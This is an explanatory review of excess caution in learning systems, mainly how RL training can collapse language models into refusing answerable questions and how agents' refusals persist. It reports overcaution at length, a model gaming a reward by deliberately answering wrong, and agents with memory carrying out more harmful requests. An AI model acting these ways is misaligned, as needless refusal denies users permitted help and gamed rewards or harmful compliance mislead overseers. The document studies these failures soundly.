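A learner that doesn't know $T$ or $M_-$ in advance can adjust the rate as it goes. Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé (2020) use such a method for labelling text in *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance*. Their program consults an expert when it predicts that the expert would disagree with an automatic label. If it consulted the expert only then, it would never discover the disagreements it failed to predict, so it sometimes consults the expert anyway, with a basic probability of $\sqrt{(m+1)/t}$, where $m$ is the number of mistakes found and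 $t$ is the number of cases checked so far. If it has found no mistakes, the probability is 10% after 100 cases and 1% after 10,000. Three mistakes among the 10,000 would double it to 2%.

### Auditing 10,000 rejections

Random checks also show how cautious a system has been. Suppose a system has rejected 10,000 cases. Its operators check a random 500 of them (5%) and find that 40 were acceptable. That is 8% of the sample, so they estimate that the system wrongly rejected about 800 cases. With 95% confidence, the true number is between about 570 and 1,030. If they checked 2,000 cases and again found 8% acceptable, the range would narrow to about 690 to 910.

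Rare mistakes are harder to detect. If only 10 of the 10,000 rejections were wrong, a check of 500 would miss all of them about 60% of the time. Even if a check of 500 finds no mistakes, there could still be nearly 60 among the 10,000.

The operators know roughly how many rejections were wrong, but not which ones. Accepting everything would be a mistake, since 92% of the rejections were right. They need to find out what the 40 acceptable cases have in common. Suppose 50 of the 500 checked cases belong to one category, and 30 of those 50 were acceptable. This suggests that about 60% of the rejected cases in that category are acceptable, like the unfamiliar option that succeeds 60% of the time. But with only 50 checks, the true share could be anywhere from about 46% to 74%, so the operators can't yet be confident that it exceeds the default's 50%.

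Operators may prefer to check doubtful cases more often. They then have to weight each result by one over the probability of checking that case:

$$\widehat N=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{checked and acceptable}}\frac{1}{q_i},$$

where $q_i$ is that probability. Suppose they check 20% of 2,000 borderline rejections and 1.25% of the other 8,000, again 500 in total, and find 38 and 2 acceptable cases. The correct estimate is $38/0.2+2/0.0125=350$, while treating the sample as representative would give 800. Each acceptable case among the confident rejections stands for 80, so one more would have raised the estimate to 430. *PinSieve* (2026), which describes a content-checking system in commercial use, applies the same weighting to items that the system passes without human review. It also caps extreme weights, which makes the estimate steadier but can bias it.

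*Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2007) describes a similar experiment at a South African lender, which encouraged its loan officers to approve randomly selected applicants it had narrowly rejected. The loans appear to have been profitable, so the lender had probably been too cautious about these applicants. The borrowers also had more work and went hungry less than those who remained without credit.

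### When a check is too dangerous

If the operators can check a case only by accepting it, the audit of 500 also lets through 460 bad ones. When a wrong acceptance is no worse than a wrong rejection, the audit can soon prevent more harm than it causes, provided the results help the system avoid most of the 800 wrong rejections in the next batch. If each wrong acceptance does 20 times as much harm as a wrong rejection, the audit does as much harm as 9,200 wrong rejections. Even a system that avoided every wrong rejection afterwards would need more than 11 further batches of 10,000 to make up for that.

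If each check carries a 0.3% risk of a fatal accident, as in the earlier example, the chance of at least one accident in 500 checks is 78%. An exploration budget would not prevent such an accident.

A lender can reduce the danger by checking only borderline cases. *Microcredit in Theory and Practice Using Randomized Credit Scoring for Impact Evaluation* describes a lender in Manila that used a model to separate marginal applicants from clearly creditworthy or uncreditworthy ones, and approved the marginal ones with preset probabilities. This protects the lender from its worst risks but doesn't directly test the model's most confident rejections. If the model is badly wrong about some group, it may classify everyone in that group as clearly uncreditworthy.

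Doctors cannot randomly reverse a decision to end life support to test a prognosis. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) examines predictions of recovery after cardiac arrest, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed. For the uncertain cases, its evaluation relies on experts' estimates of what would have happened. Using these estimates harms nobody, but like a mentor's advice, they may contain the same misconception as the original decisions.

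Designers who can't check rejected cases should at least not treat the accepted ones as typical. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example that fits a lender with two groups of applicants, all of whom would repay. The smaller group makes up 10% of the total. The lender's model has a single adjustable number, and raising it increases the estimated chance of repayment for the smaller group while lowering it for the larger one. If the model starts out slightly in favour of the smaller group, the lender accepts only that group, and everyone in it repays. Retraining on these results pushes the number to its maximum. If the maximum is 5, the model gives the larger group a 0.7% chance of repaying. If it had been trained on labels for every applicant, the model would have treated the groups alike and accepted everyone.

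Valdrighi and colleagues propose a method that uses the observed labels for accepted cases and assumes the worst about rejected ones, within known limits on how likely each is to be acceptable. They prove that if the limits are narrow or there are few rejections, one round of retraining stays close to what full information would have produced. In lending simulations, the method closely matched retraining with every label. But if designers know nothing about the rejected cases, the limits are 0 and 1, and the guarantee may be too loose to help.

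### Missing data and misread data

A learner can also draw the wrong conclusion from the results it does have. *Mislearning from censored data* (Kevin He, 2022) studies hiring managers who commit the gambler's fallacy, the belief that good luck is due after bad. Each manager interviews one candidate early in the season and either hires that person or waits for a second. The candidates' qualities are independent, but the managers expect a better candidate after a weak one. Experienced interviewers seem to think this way. The paper cites research on business-school admissions in which interviewers who had just seen unusually weak applicants expected the next one to be well above average.

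Managers who find a good first candidate stop looking, so their records include a second candidate only when the first was weak. If the second is good, they learn little, because they expected their luck to change. If the second is also weak, they take it as strong evidence that the labour pool is poor, and they pass this pessimism on to their successors.

An earlier version of the paper, *Mislearning from Censored Data* (He, 2018), gives a formula for the result when qualities follow a normal distribution:

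$$\mu_2^*=\mu_2-\gamma\left(\mu_1-E[X_1\mid X_1\le c]\right).$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the true average qualities of early and late candidates, $X_1$ is the first candidate's quality, and $c$ is the cutoff above which managers hire that candidate. The strength of the fallacy is $\gamma$, and $\mu_2^*$ is the average quality that managers come to believe late candidates have.

Suppose both true averages are 0, the standard deviation is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.5. Managers who wait lose the first candidate, so the best cutoff is 0. First candidates below that cutoff average −0.80, which leads managers to expect second candidates to be 0.40 better than the late average. The second candidates they see average 0, so they conclude that the late average is −0.40.

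The next managers therefore settle for weaker first candidates and lower the cutoff to −0.27. They now wait for a second candidate only when the first is even worse, expect a larger improvement and are more disappointed when it doesn't come. Over successive generations the belief falls to about −0.51 and the cutoff to −0.34. The share of searches that end without a second candidate rises from 50% to 63%, so the managers' pessimism leaves them with less evidence. In this example, the average quality of the people they hire falls only slightly, from 0.40 to 0.38.

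This pessimism requires both the fallacy and the missing results. Managers without the fallacy would learn the correct average from the same incomplete records. Managers with the fallacy would also learn it if they always saw both candidates, because the improvements they expected after weak candidates would balance the declines they expected after strong ones.

Kevin He points out that the outcome is not a self-confirming equilibrium, because the managers' own records contradict their beliefs. They expect a worse first candidate to be followed by a better second one, but the records show no such pattern. They could discover this by sorting old records, without interviewing anyone new. The pessimist with 50 candidate rules could not correct itself this way, because all 50 rules fit everything it had seen.

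A subsidy for longer searches would make managers more selective, which would reduce their pessimism but not remove it. Random checks can remove it, but only if managers weight the results correctly. Suppose they interview a second candidate in a random 5% of the searches where they would normally stop. If they add these results to the rest without reweighting, their belief about the average at a cutoff of 0 improves only from −0.40 to −0.36. If they count each extra result 20 times, to represent the searches they did not continue, that belief becomes correct even though they still commit the fallacy.

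## Whether training corrects a language model that declines too often

Developers usually train a language model on questions whose answers they already know, so they can grade any answer immediately. A wrong answer during training also harms nobody. Training is therefore a good opportunity to correct a model that declines too often. Whether it works depends on how the developers score refusals and whether the model still gives some answers to grade.

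### A scoring rule for "I don't know"

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. They argue that this is one reason models make up answers, and they propose scoring in which a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $\lambda$ points, and abstaining scores 0.

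If the model has a probability $q$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$q-\lambda(1-q)=(1+\lambda)q-\lambda .$$

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, when

$$q>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

A penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, a penalty of 3 sets it at 75%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the threshold in their instructions, so that one model can adapt to each test.

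The rule was proposed for tests, but other researchers have used it as a reward in training. If a model accurately estimated its chance of being right and always chose the action with the highest expected reward, it would answer exactly the questions it should. But training doesn't work that way, because it changes the model in small steps based on the responses the model happens to give.

### Learning from sampled answers

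In reinforcement learning, a language model typically responds to each training question several times, and a grader scores the responses. Training then makes responses with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also divides each score's difference from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

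If the model refuses every time it responds to a question, all the responses score 0. None is better than average, so the model learns nothing from that question. With eight responses per question, all eight are refusals 0.4% of the time if the model answers half the time, 92% of the time if it answers 1% of the time, and 99.2% of the time if it answers 0.1% of the time.

Training a model that declines too often resembles one-sided feedback, except that the developers have the right answer even when the model declines. The training program uses the right answer only to grade answers the model gives. A model that declines half the questions it could answer still produces plenty of evidence that it is too cautious, while one that declines nearly all of them produces almost none.

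### How training can silence a model

A model can end up in this silent state even if it starts out answering nearly everything, as Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*. The "reward gradient" is the signal from the reward that adjusts the model's parameters. The "KL anchor" is a penalty that developers often add to keep the model close to its original behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities.

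Suppose the model answers with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-v})$, where $v$ is a number it computes from the question. Let $v_0$ be the original value of $v$ and $\beta$ the strength of the anchor. The total push on $v$ is then

$$p(1-p)\left[(1+\lambda)q-\lambda-\beta(v-v_0)\right].$$

The first part of the bracket comes from the reward and the last part from the anchor. The factor $p(1-p)$ multiplies both, and it falls from 0.25 when the model answers half the time to about 0.001 when it answers once in 1,000 tries. So as the model stops answering, the reward signal that could get it answering again and the pull towards its original behaviour both nearly disappear.

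This does little harm if each question has its own $v$. If the anchor is weak, each $v$ then moves to the correct side of the threshold, though perhaps slowly. It becomes a problem when questions share the settings that determine $v$.

Suppose $\lambda=1$ and a model gets the easiest fifth of questions right 90% of the time and the rest right 27.5% of the time, for an average accuracy of 40%. The average reward is 0.8 for answering an easy question and −0.45 for answering a hard one, so answering everything gives $0.2\times0.8-0.8\times0.45=-0.2$ per question. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, which gives 0.16 per question overall. But if the model starts with a single $v$ for all questions, the reward pushes that $v$ down, and the model becomes less likely to answer even the easy ones.

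If we ignore the anchor, $1/p$ grows by about 0.2 per unit of training time once answers are rare. After $t$ units, $p$ is therefore about $5/t$ and the average loss is about $1/t$. At $t=1{,}000$, the model answers 0.5% of questions and loses an average of 0.001 per question. Developers watching the average reward would see it rise from −0.2 almost to zero, which looks like progress. Che and colleagues proved that, during a long middle stretch of training, the loss falls in proportion to $1/t$, apart from logarithmic factors.

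The anchor does little to prevent this. If the model originally answered 88% of questions, it lost an average of about 0.176 per question. Total silence removes that loss, and its divergence from the original behaviour is $\ln(1/0.12)$, or about 2.1. Silence therefore scores better than the original behaviour unless $\beta$ is above about 0.08, and typical values are between 0.001 and 0.05. With $\beta=0.01$, the anchor and the reward would balance when the model answered about 1.5 questions in 100 million. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would make the penalty for total silence infinite and, in this example, keep the answer rate at about 4%.

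Che and colleagues identify three conditions for the collapse:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
- The model decides whether to answer different questions using the same settings and a signal with a limited range.
- Refusing is a separate action that the model can choose during training.

Removing any one of these prevents the collapse in the class of models they analysed. If the average accuracy in the example were 55%, answering everything would score an average of 0.1 per question, and the shared push would be towards answering.

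In theory, a model that declines too often can recover during training. The few answers it still gives can teach it to favour easy questions, and eventually the reward from these is high enough that training pushes it to answer more often. But this learning slows as answers become rarer, and the signal's limited range restricts how sharply the model can separate easy questions from hard ones. Developers may stop training long before the model recovers.

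### How group normalisation changes the penalty

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also undo the designers' choice of penalty. Suppose a group of $G$ responses contains one answer with score $r$ and $G-1$ refusals. The average is $r/G$ and the standard deviation is $|r|\sqrt{G-1}/G$, so the answer's normalised score is

$$\frac{r-r/G}{|r|\sqrt{G-1}/G}=\pm\sqrt{G-1}.$$

The size of the penalty $r$ cancels out. In a group of eight, a right answer gets about +2.6 and a wrong one about −2.6, whether $r$ is 1 or 100. So when answers are rare, training pushes the model towards answering whenever it is right more than half the time.

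With $\lambda=4.5$, the intended threshold is 82%. Answering a question that the model gets right 60% of the time has an expected score of −1.2, but if the model rarely answers it, GRPO would still make answers more common. Once groups regularly contain several answers, the size of the penalty matters again and GRPO makes answers less common. If each question has its own $v$, the answer rate for such questions settles at a level roughly proportional to $1/G$, where $G$ is the group size.

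Some developers discard groups of responses whose scores are all equal and sample new groups. Che and colleagues proved that this doesn't prevent the collapse. Each update then has an effect, but it requires more sampled responses, and the reward's expected effect per sampled response doesn't change.

### Experiments with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters

Che and colleagues tested the theory on two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model, using short factual questions. The model had to begin each response with a symbol for either answering or refusing. They set $\lambda$ at 4.5 and chose a mixture of questions so that answering all of them would lose many points. The model answered 80% of these questions correctly only 15% to 35% of the time, and the rest at least 90% of the time. They trained without dividing by the standard deviation, so group normalisation could not have caused the results.

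In all three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the median probability of answering 500 high-accuracy questions that it had not trained on fell from 100% to below 1% within ten updates, and to at most 0.002% by update 8,000. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was right 94% to 97% of the time, so its error was declining questions it could answer correctly.

The researchers repeated each run without the reward signal from the low-accuracy questions. The median probability of answering the high-accuracy questions then stayed at 100%, which is strong evidence that this signal had made the model stop answering them. In the models that had stopped answering, the push from the reward was exactly 0 on a fixed set of questions, and the push from the anchor was below $2\times10^{-10}$. In the comparison run, the push from the reward was 108.

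The model with 7 billion parameters started out more cautious. When it could refuse, it answered only 51% of the questions it was able to answer. It too had almost stopped answering by the tenth update, and its probability of answering stayed at about 1 in 10,000 for roughly 6,000 updates. It started answering again between updates 6,310 and 7,943. By the end, its median probability of answering was back at 100%, but the mean was 65%, so it still declined many questions it could answer. This was a single run, and none of the smaller models recovered within 8,000 updates, so the experiment gives little idea of how long recovery usually takes.

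Training corrected excess caution quickly in the comparison run at this size, which had no reward signal from the hard questions. The median probability of answering rose from about 56% to 93% in ten updates and then to 100%. Although the model declined about half the time at first, it still gave enough answers to learn from.

### Answering everything in training

The repair that Che and colleagues propose is to remove refusal from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. Developers apply the threshold only when people use the model, by withholding answers with too little confidence. The training reward is

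$$\alpha Y+1-(Y-c)^2,$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last part is the Brier score, a standard measure of how well stated probabilities match results.

The average gradient of this reward with respect to the model's reported confidence $c$ is $2(q-c)$, where $q$ is the true success rate, so training moves $c$ towards $q$. If the model reports zero confidence in an answer that is right 90% of the time, the gradient is 1.8, close to its maximum of 2. The model still has to answer when its confidence is low, so training still produces evidence that can correct that confidence.

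The weight $\alpha$ has to be above 1. With the Brier score alone, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% scores 0.79 on average, but it could score 1 by deliberately answering wrong and reporting 0%. With $\alpha=2$, the honest attempt scores 1.39 on average and the deliberate mistake still scores 1. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) had already combined a reward for correctness with a Brier score, and reported improvements in both accuracy and calibration. The newer paper explains why moving the decision to abstain out of training matters.

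In the three smaller runs, the share of high-accuracy questions that passed the 82% confidence threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run of the larger model, 98% passed by the end, and accuracy reached 94%. A small added component estimated confidence by reading the model's internal state. The researchers did not test whether a model can learn to state its confidence in words equally well.

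In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) also don't train the model itself to abstain. They train a small network to predict, while the model is still working on a problem, whether the model's final answer will be right. If the prediction falls below a threshold, the model stops. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the language model Phi-3 got 16% right when it answered everything. When it abstained on 90% of the problems, 64% of its remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the other methods tested.

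Out of 100 problems, the model would give about six right answers instead of 16, which is a large loss to accept for accuracy. But it can still solve the other ten, and operators who think it abstains too often can change the threshold for abstaining without retraining it.

### Methods that report balanced abstention

Several teams have trained models that can refuse and report no collapse. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with the simplest version of the rule: +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They say that refusals become less likely in any group that contains a right answer. But by GRPO's formula, this happens only if right answers outnumber wrong ones, as a 50% threshold requires. In a group with one right answer, three wrong ones and four refusals, the average reward is −0.25, so the refusals score above average and become more likely.

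The main results are for Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, answering questions using retrieved documents. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. The model abstained on the remaining 24%. When the researchers gave half a point for abstaining, which raises the confidence threshold for answering to 75%, abstention rose to 33.7%. Compared with the neutral reward, wrong answers fell by 3.6 percentage points, but right answers fell by 6.1.

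The same study shows that a model can generalise badly if it learns to refuse from fixed examples. One comparison method, R-Tuning, labels a question "I don't know" if the model fails it in all of 256 attempts, then trains the model to copy these labels. After this training on factual questions, a model that had solved 83% of a set of school mathematics problems declined 91.3% of them. The model trained with TruthRL declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

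In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained agents that search an encyclopedia before answering. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. When abstaining earned a fixed reward of only 0.05, an agent that had not first learned from examples of successful searches ended up declining 99.9% of questions. Under this rule, answering earns more on average than abstaining whenever the chance of success is above 5%, and the same agent reached 49.3% accuracy when abstaining earned nothing. The researchers think the training failed because refusing is much easier than searching. The agent gave up before it had learned to search well, much as a learner in the hot stove effect drops an option after poor early results.

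The AWA-RL method sets the reward for abstaining separately for each question. It first measures the rate $p$ at which a version of the agent that doesn't abstain gets the question right. The basic reward for abstaining is then $1-p^\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a "courage" factor. With $\gamma=0.2$, this reward is about 0.17 for a question with a 40% success rate and 0.02 for one with a 90% success rate. Answering then has the higher expected reward whenever the success rate is above about 25%. AWA-RL also lowers the reward for abstaining whenever the agent declines more often than these success rates predict.

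| Training | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, no reward for abstaining | 49.3% | 1.7% | 49.0% |
| No examples, fixed reward of 0.05 | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| No examples, AWA-RL | 45.9% | 24.6% | 29.5% |
| Examples first, no reward for abstaining | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Examples first, fixed reward of 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Examples first, AWA-RL | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |

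Agents that had seen examples gave about as many wrong answers under AWA-RL as under the fixed reward of 0.2, but their share of right answers was four percentage points higher. The penalty for excess refusal has to take effect early, because it can't change an agent's behaviour on a question the agent always declines.

*TIAR*, by Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), estimates the success rate during training instead. It starts from TruthRL's rewards and adds $1-2\hat p$ to the normalised score of each refusal, where $\hat p$ is the share of attempts in the same group that are right. If three of four attempts are right, each refusal loses 0.5. If a group contains no attempts, $\hat p$ is undefined and the method makes no adjustment, so it can't correct a model that always refuses either.

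The gains over TruthRL were small. With Llama 3.1, a combined measure of correct and needless abstention improved on 17 of 31 datasets, while average accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 72.7% for TruthRL. With Qwen3, needless abstention increased on one set of questions about things nobody can know. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences this small could be due to chance.

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) uses questions that developers had labelled answerable or unanswerable. An unanswerable question might be a mathematics problem with a missing quantity. On an answerable question, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1. On an unanswerable question, abstaining earns 0.3, plus 0.7 if the model correctly explains what is missing.

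The penalty of −1 makes a large difference when the model is uncertain whether a question is answerable. Suppose it would get the question right 60% of the time if it were answerable, and could explain what was missing if it weren't. Abstaining then has the higher expected reward once the chance that the question is unanswerable exceeds 38% without the penalty, or 62% with it.

In the experiments, a model with 3 billion parameters originally declined 18.8% of answerable questions. It declined 36.2% after training without the penalty and 20.4% after training with it, so the penalty prevented most of the increase in needless refusals but didn't bring them below the original rate. Training with the penalty also raised correct refusals of unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 68.1%.

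When Liang and colleagues left unanswerable questions out of the training, needless refusals fell to 0.5%, but the model declined only 4.4% of the questions it should have declined. Training a model to answer more questions is easy, but getting it to answer more of the right ones is harder and requires developers to know which refusals were mistakes.

### Which training runs the theorem covers

Che and colleagues say that their theorem is compatible with the success of TruthRL and TIAR. Both use a penalty of 1, so group normalisation does not change the 50% threshold. Che and colleagues also suggest that the training questions may have been easy enough that a model could earn points by answering all of them, especially with retrieved documents.

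*TruthRL* supports this explanation for the runs with retrieval. When the researchers gave refusals the same score as wrong answers, the models stopped abstaining and got 54% to 60% of the test questions right, which is above the threshold. Without retrieval, Qwen2.5 got 35% right and Llama 3.1 got 43%, so answering everything would have lost points. Yet after training with the usual rewards, Qwen2.5 still answered about a third of these questions and Llama 3.1 answered 55%. If the training questions were similar, the first condition held and the models didn't collapse. They may have told easy questions from hard ones well enough for training to affect the two kinds differently, but neither paper tests this.

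The theorem also doesn't cover models that can refuse in their own words at any point in a response, or several standard features of training programs, such as limits on the size of each update. The full mathematical result assumes that separate settings produce the content of answers and refusals, which isn't true of ordinary language models. The collapse still occurred in experiments on ordinary models, but only in one family of models, with a forced choice at the start of each response and a mixture of questions designed to lose points.

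The first condition may be common on hard questions. In a 2025 test of factual knowledge with a penalty of 1, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero. Che and colleagues calculate that training the others on such questions would initially make them refuse more often, if each model refuses whenever its confidence is below a fixed level. They exclude models that refuse because of a safety policy. Such a model may know the answer, and a grader can't tell from an answer key whether the model should have given it.

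## Whether safety-tuned models in use find out that their caution was mistaken

Once people are using a language model, there is no answer key to check its refusals against, and its parameters usually stay fixed until the developer trains it again. If it refuses a harmless request because it takes the request to be dangerous, evidence from the user or from the model itself could still change its behaviour later in the same conversation. An agent, meaning a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, may also gather evidence as it works and keep notes to consult in later tasks. Otherwise the developer has to notice the mistake and correct it in a new version.

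### Exploring within a conversation

A model can learn from earlier parts of a conversation even though its parameters don't change, and researchers test this with bandit problems described in words. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 five options, one of which succeeded 60% of the time and the others 40%. With the simplest instructions, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best option altogether in more than 60% of 20 runs, each 500 rounds long, usually after trying it only a handful of times. In other set-ups, models chose all the options about equally often until the end.

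A model explored well in only one set-up. The researchers hinted to GPT-4 that it should explore, told it to reason step by step, and gave it each option's average result and number of tries instead of a list of past results. The same set-up failed when GPT-4 got the list instead of the summary. These models date from 2023, but ordinary conversations still don't give a model a summary of how well each kind of response has worked.

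Training on bandit problems helps in some ways. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on five-option problems with noisy rewards and tested them on 64 new problems of 300 rounds each. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter version, the optimistic rule UCB and a greedy rule.

| Learner | Average reward per round | Rounds with the best option | Runs without the best option after round 150 |
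|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 before training | 0.79 | 63% | 0 of 64 |
| Trained on the rewards themselves | 1.01 | 80% | 3 of 64 |
| Trained to copy worked examples of UCB | 1.05 | 81% | 4 of 64 |
| Trained with a reward for matching UCB's choices | 1.05 | 86% | 6 of 64 |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 3 of 64 |
| Greedy rule | 1.01 | 72% | 16 of 64 |

The trained models earned more, but they permanently abandoned the best option more often. The counts are small, and a difference between zero runs and three could easily be due to chance, though a difference between zero and six is harder to attribute to it. The untrained model never abandoned the best option, partly because it kept trying the poor ones too.

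The reasoning of the model trained to match UCB's choices suggests a cause. UCB adds a bonus of $C\sqrt{\ln t/N}$ to an option's average, where $t$ is the number of rounds so far, $N$ is the number of times the learner has tried the option, and $C$ is a constant. In 98% of its explanations, the model instead used

$$C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{N}}.$$

If $C$ is 0.5 and the learner has tried an option twice, UCB's bonus grows from 0.54 in round 10 to 0.84 in round 300, so a neglected option eventually gets another try. The model's bonus stays at 0.37 however many rounds pass. An option that looks bad after two tries can therefore stay abandoned, as could also happen with the optimistic learners with fixed confidence that Banihashem and colleagues studied. Chen and colleagues think the model learned a fixed bonus because UCB mostly picks the option with the best average late in a run. A model could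 earn most of the imitation reward by doing the same.

Language models also start with expectations from their training text. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a choice of three options that yielded 75, 50 and 25. In one version the options were fields with misleading names. The "Arid Desert" yielded 75 and the "Productive Grassland" 25. The yields did not vary, so one try of each field was enough to find the best.

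The researchers scored regret from 0, for always choosing the best option, to 1, for always choosing the worst. OLMo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion parameters, scored 0.97, so it spent almost every round on the worst field. Qwen3-32B scored 0.28. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the newest of the three, scored 0.15, the same as UCB. But when the task was to recommend clothes and general knowledge pointed to the wrong items, Gemini's score rose to 0.56.

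The models explored much more when all the rewards were negative. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models judge a reward against the range they expect from their training text. If so, a yield of 25 would seem good enough to a model that hasn't seen the desert produce 75.

Of these experiments, this one most resembles a mistaken refusal, because wording alone steers the model away from the better choice. The word "kill" might similarly make a question about stopping a computer program look dangerous. All three studies show weak exploration, but caution may not be the cause. Nothing in the farming task makes the desert dangerous, and a model may stay on the grassland because it predicts better results there. The models were also much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026.

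A bandit problem also gives the model a result for every choice. After a refusal, the model gets only the user's next message, which provides some evidence if the user explains why the request is harmless. If the user leaves instead, the model gets no evidence.

### Refusals that lead to more refusals

Whatever the user does, the conversation now contains a refusal, which can affect what the model does next. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, tested this on seven open models. They began each conversation with up to 20 harmful requests, each followed by a short refusal, and then gave the agent ordinary tasks such as checking a bank balance or listing files.

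Correct refusals made some models refuse harmless tasks later in the same conversation. After 20 such refusals, Llama 3.1 8B refused 14.8% of the ordinary tasks, compared with none in a new conversation. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. The effect was smaller in the other five models, one of which still refused fewer than 1% of the tasks.

A new conversation can clear such a pattern. In *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, Gupta gave four models 400 prompts that were unclear, contradictory or nonsensical. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced a run of refusals when ambiguous prompts followed one another in a single thread, but the run disappeared in a revised analysis that gave each prompt its own session. The models more often made the opposite mistake. Depending on the model, 58% to 98.8% of responses gave a substantive answer when the model should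 have asked for clarification or declined.

Starting a new conversation doesn't help if the caution comes from training. Sun and colleagues further trained (fine-tuned) Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 18,749 examples in which an agent refuses harmful requests and uses tools to carry out harmless ones. They tested it on harmful requests and on two sets of ordinary tasks that require tools, both in new conversations and after 20 other ordinary tasks.

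| Version of Qwen3-4B | Harmful requests handled safely | Success on BFCL (multi-step tasks) | Success on API-Bank (tool calls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, new conversation | 61% | 64% | 86% |
| Original, after 20 ordinary tasks | 81% | 66% | 82% |
| Fine-tuned, new conversation | 100% | 17% | 65% |
| Fine-tuned, after 20 ordinary tasks | 98% | 14% | 60% |

Fine-tuning made the model much safer but much less useful, and its usefulness did not recover over 20 ordinary tasks. If the model also avoided its tools during those tasks, it had few successful tool calls in the conversation to learn from.

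Sun and colleagues conclude that the model had become overly cautious and largely stopped calling tools. This fits the multi-step results better than the API-Bank results, because the API-Bank score depends on correct tool calls and the model must still have made many of them. Fine-tuning may also have damaged its skill with tools, which would lower the success rate just as reluctance would. The test covered one small model and one set of examples. The examples' creators had reported little loss of usefulness, though on easier tasks.

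### Agents that quit and ask

Caution does less harm if the agent asks a question when it stops, because the user's reply can supply the missing evidence. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models explicit instructions on when to quit a task and tested them on ToolEmu, a set of 144 simulated tasks. In ToolEmu, one language model imitates the tools and another scores the agent's safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

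In one task, the user wants to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. An agent with ordinary instructions sends the money to the first. If the agent is instructed to quit when it can't rule out harm, it stops and asks which address to use.

These instructions on when to quit raised safety scores by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. With them, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of its tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22 with almost no change in helpfulness. Telling agents just that they could quit raised safety by only 0.17, so most of them needed to know when quitting was appropriate.

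The average loss in helpfulness is small partly because half the models seldom quit. The six proprietary models quit 39% of tasks on average and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. The six open models quit 10% and gained about 0.04.

The scoring probably understates how much helpfulness an agent loses by quitting. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, points out that ToolEmu's original instructions for scoring helpfulness essentially ask whether the agent completed the task safely. An agent that guessed the Bitcoin address would lose marks for helpfulness, so quitting instead would lower its score little. Plaut removed the references to safety, and under the revised scoring a rash agent that finishes the task typically gets 3 for helpfulness, while one that refuses outright gets 0.

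ToolEmu's tasks also contain hidden risks by design, so they don't show how often an agent would quit a clear and safe task. If an agent quit such tasks too often, the operator could edit its instructions, which is much easier than retraining the model.

Many agents need more caution in these situations. Plaut ran 19 open models on ToolEmu and found that they typically acted at the first opportunity without gathering information. But in one task, a user wants the agent to send firefighters to a burning building, and refusing could be one of the most dangerous responses.

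### What an agent's memory keeps

Some agents write short notes after each task and consult the most relevant ones later, while the model's parameters stay the same. Such an agent can learn from one conversation to the next, but its notes cover only what it has done.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with this kind of memory. The models collected notes only from harmless tasks, such as using websites or doing simulated household jobs, and then received harmful requests. All seven carried out more of these requests than they had without notes. On a set of harmful browsing tasks, the share carried out rose from 37% to 51% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

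To check whether longer prompts alone could explain the change, the researchers replaced the notes with general instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful browsing tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 17%. These rates were almost the same as without notes, so the content of the notes must have caused the change.

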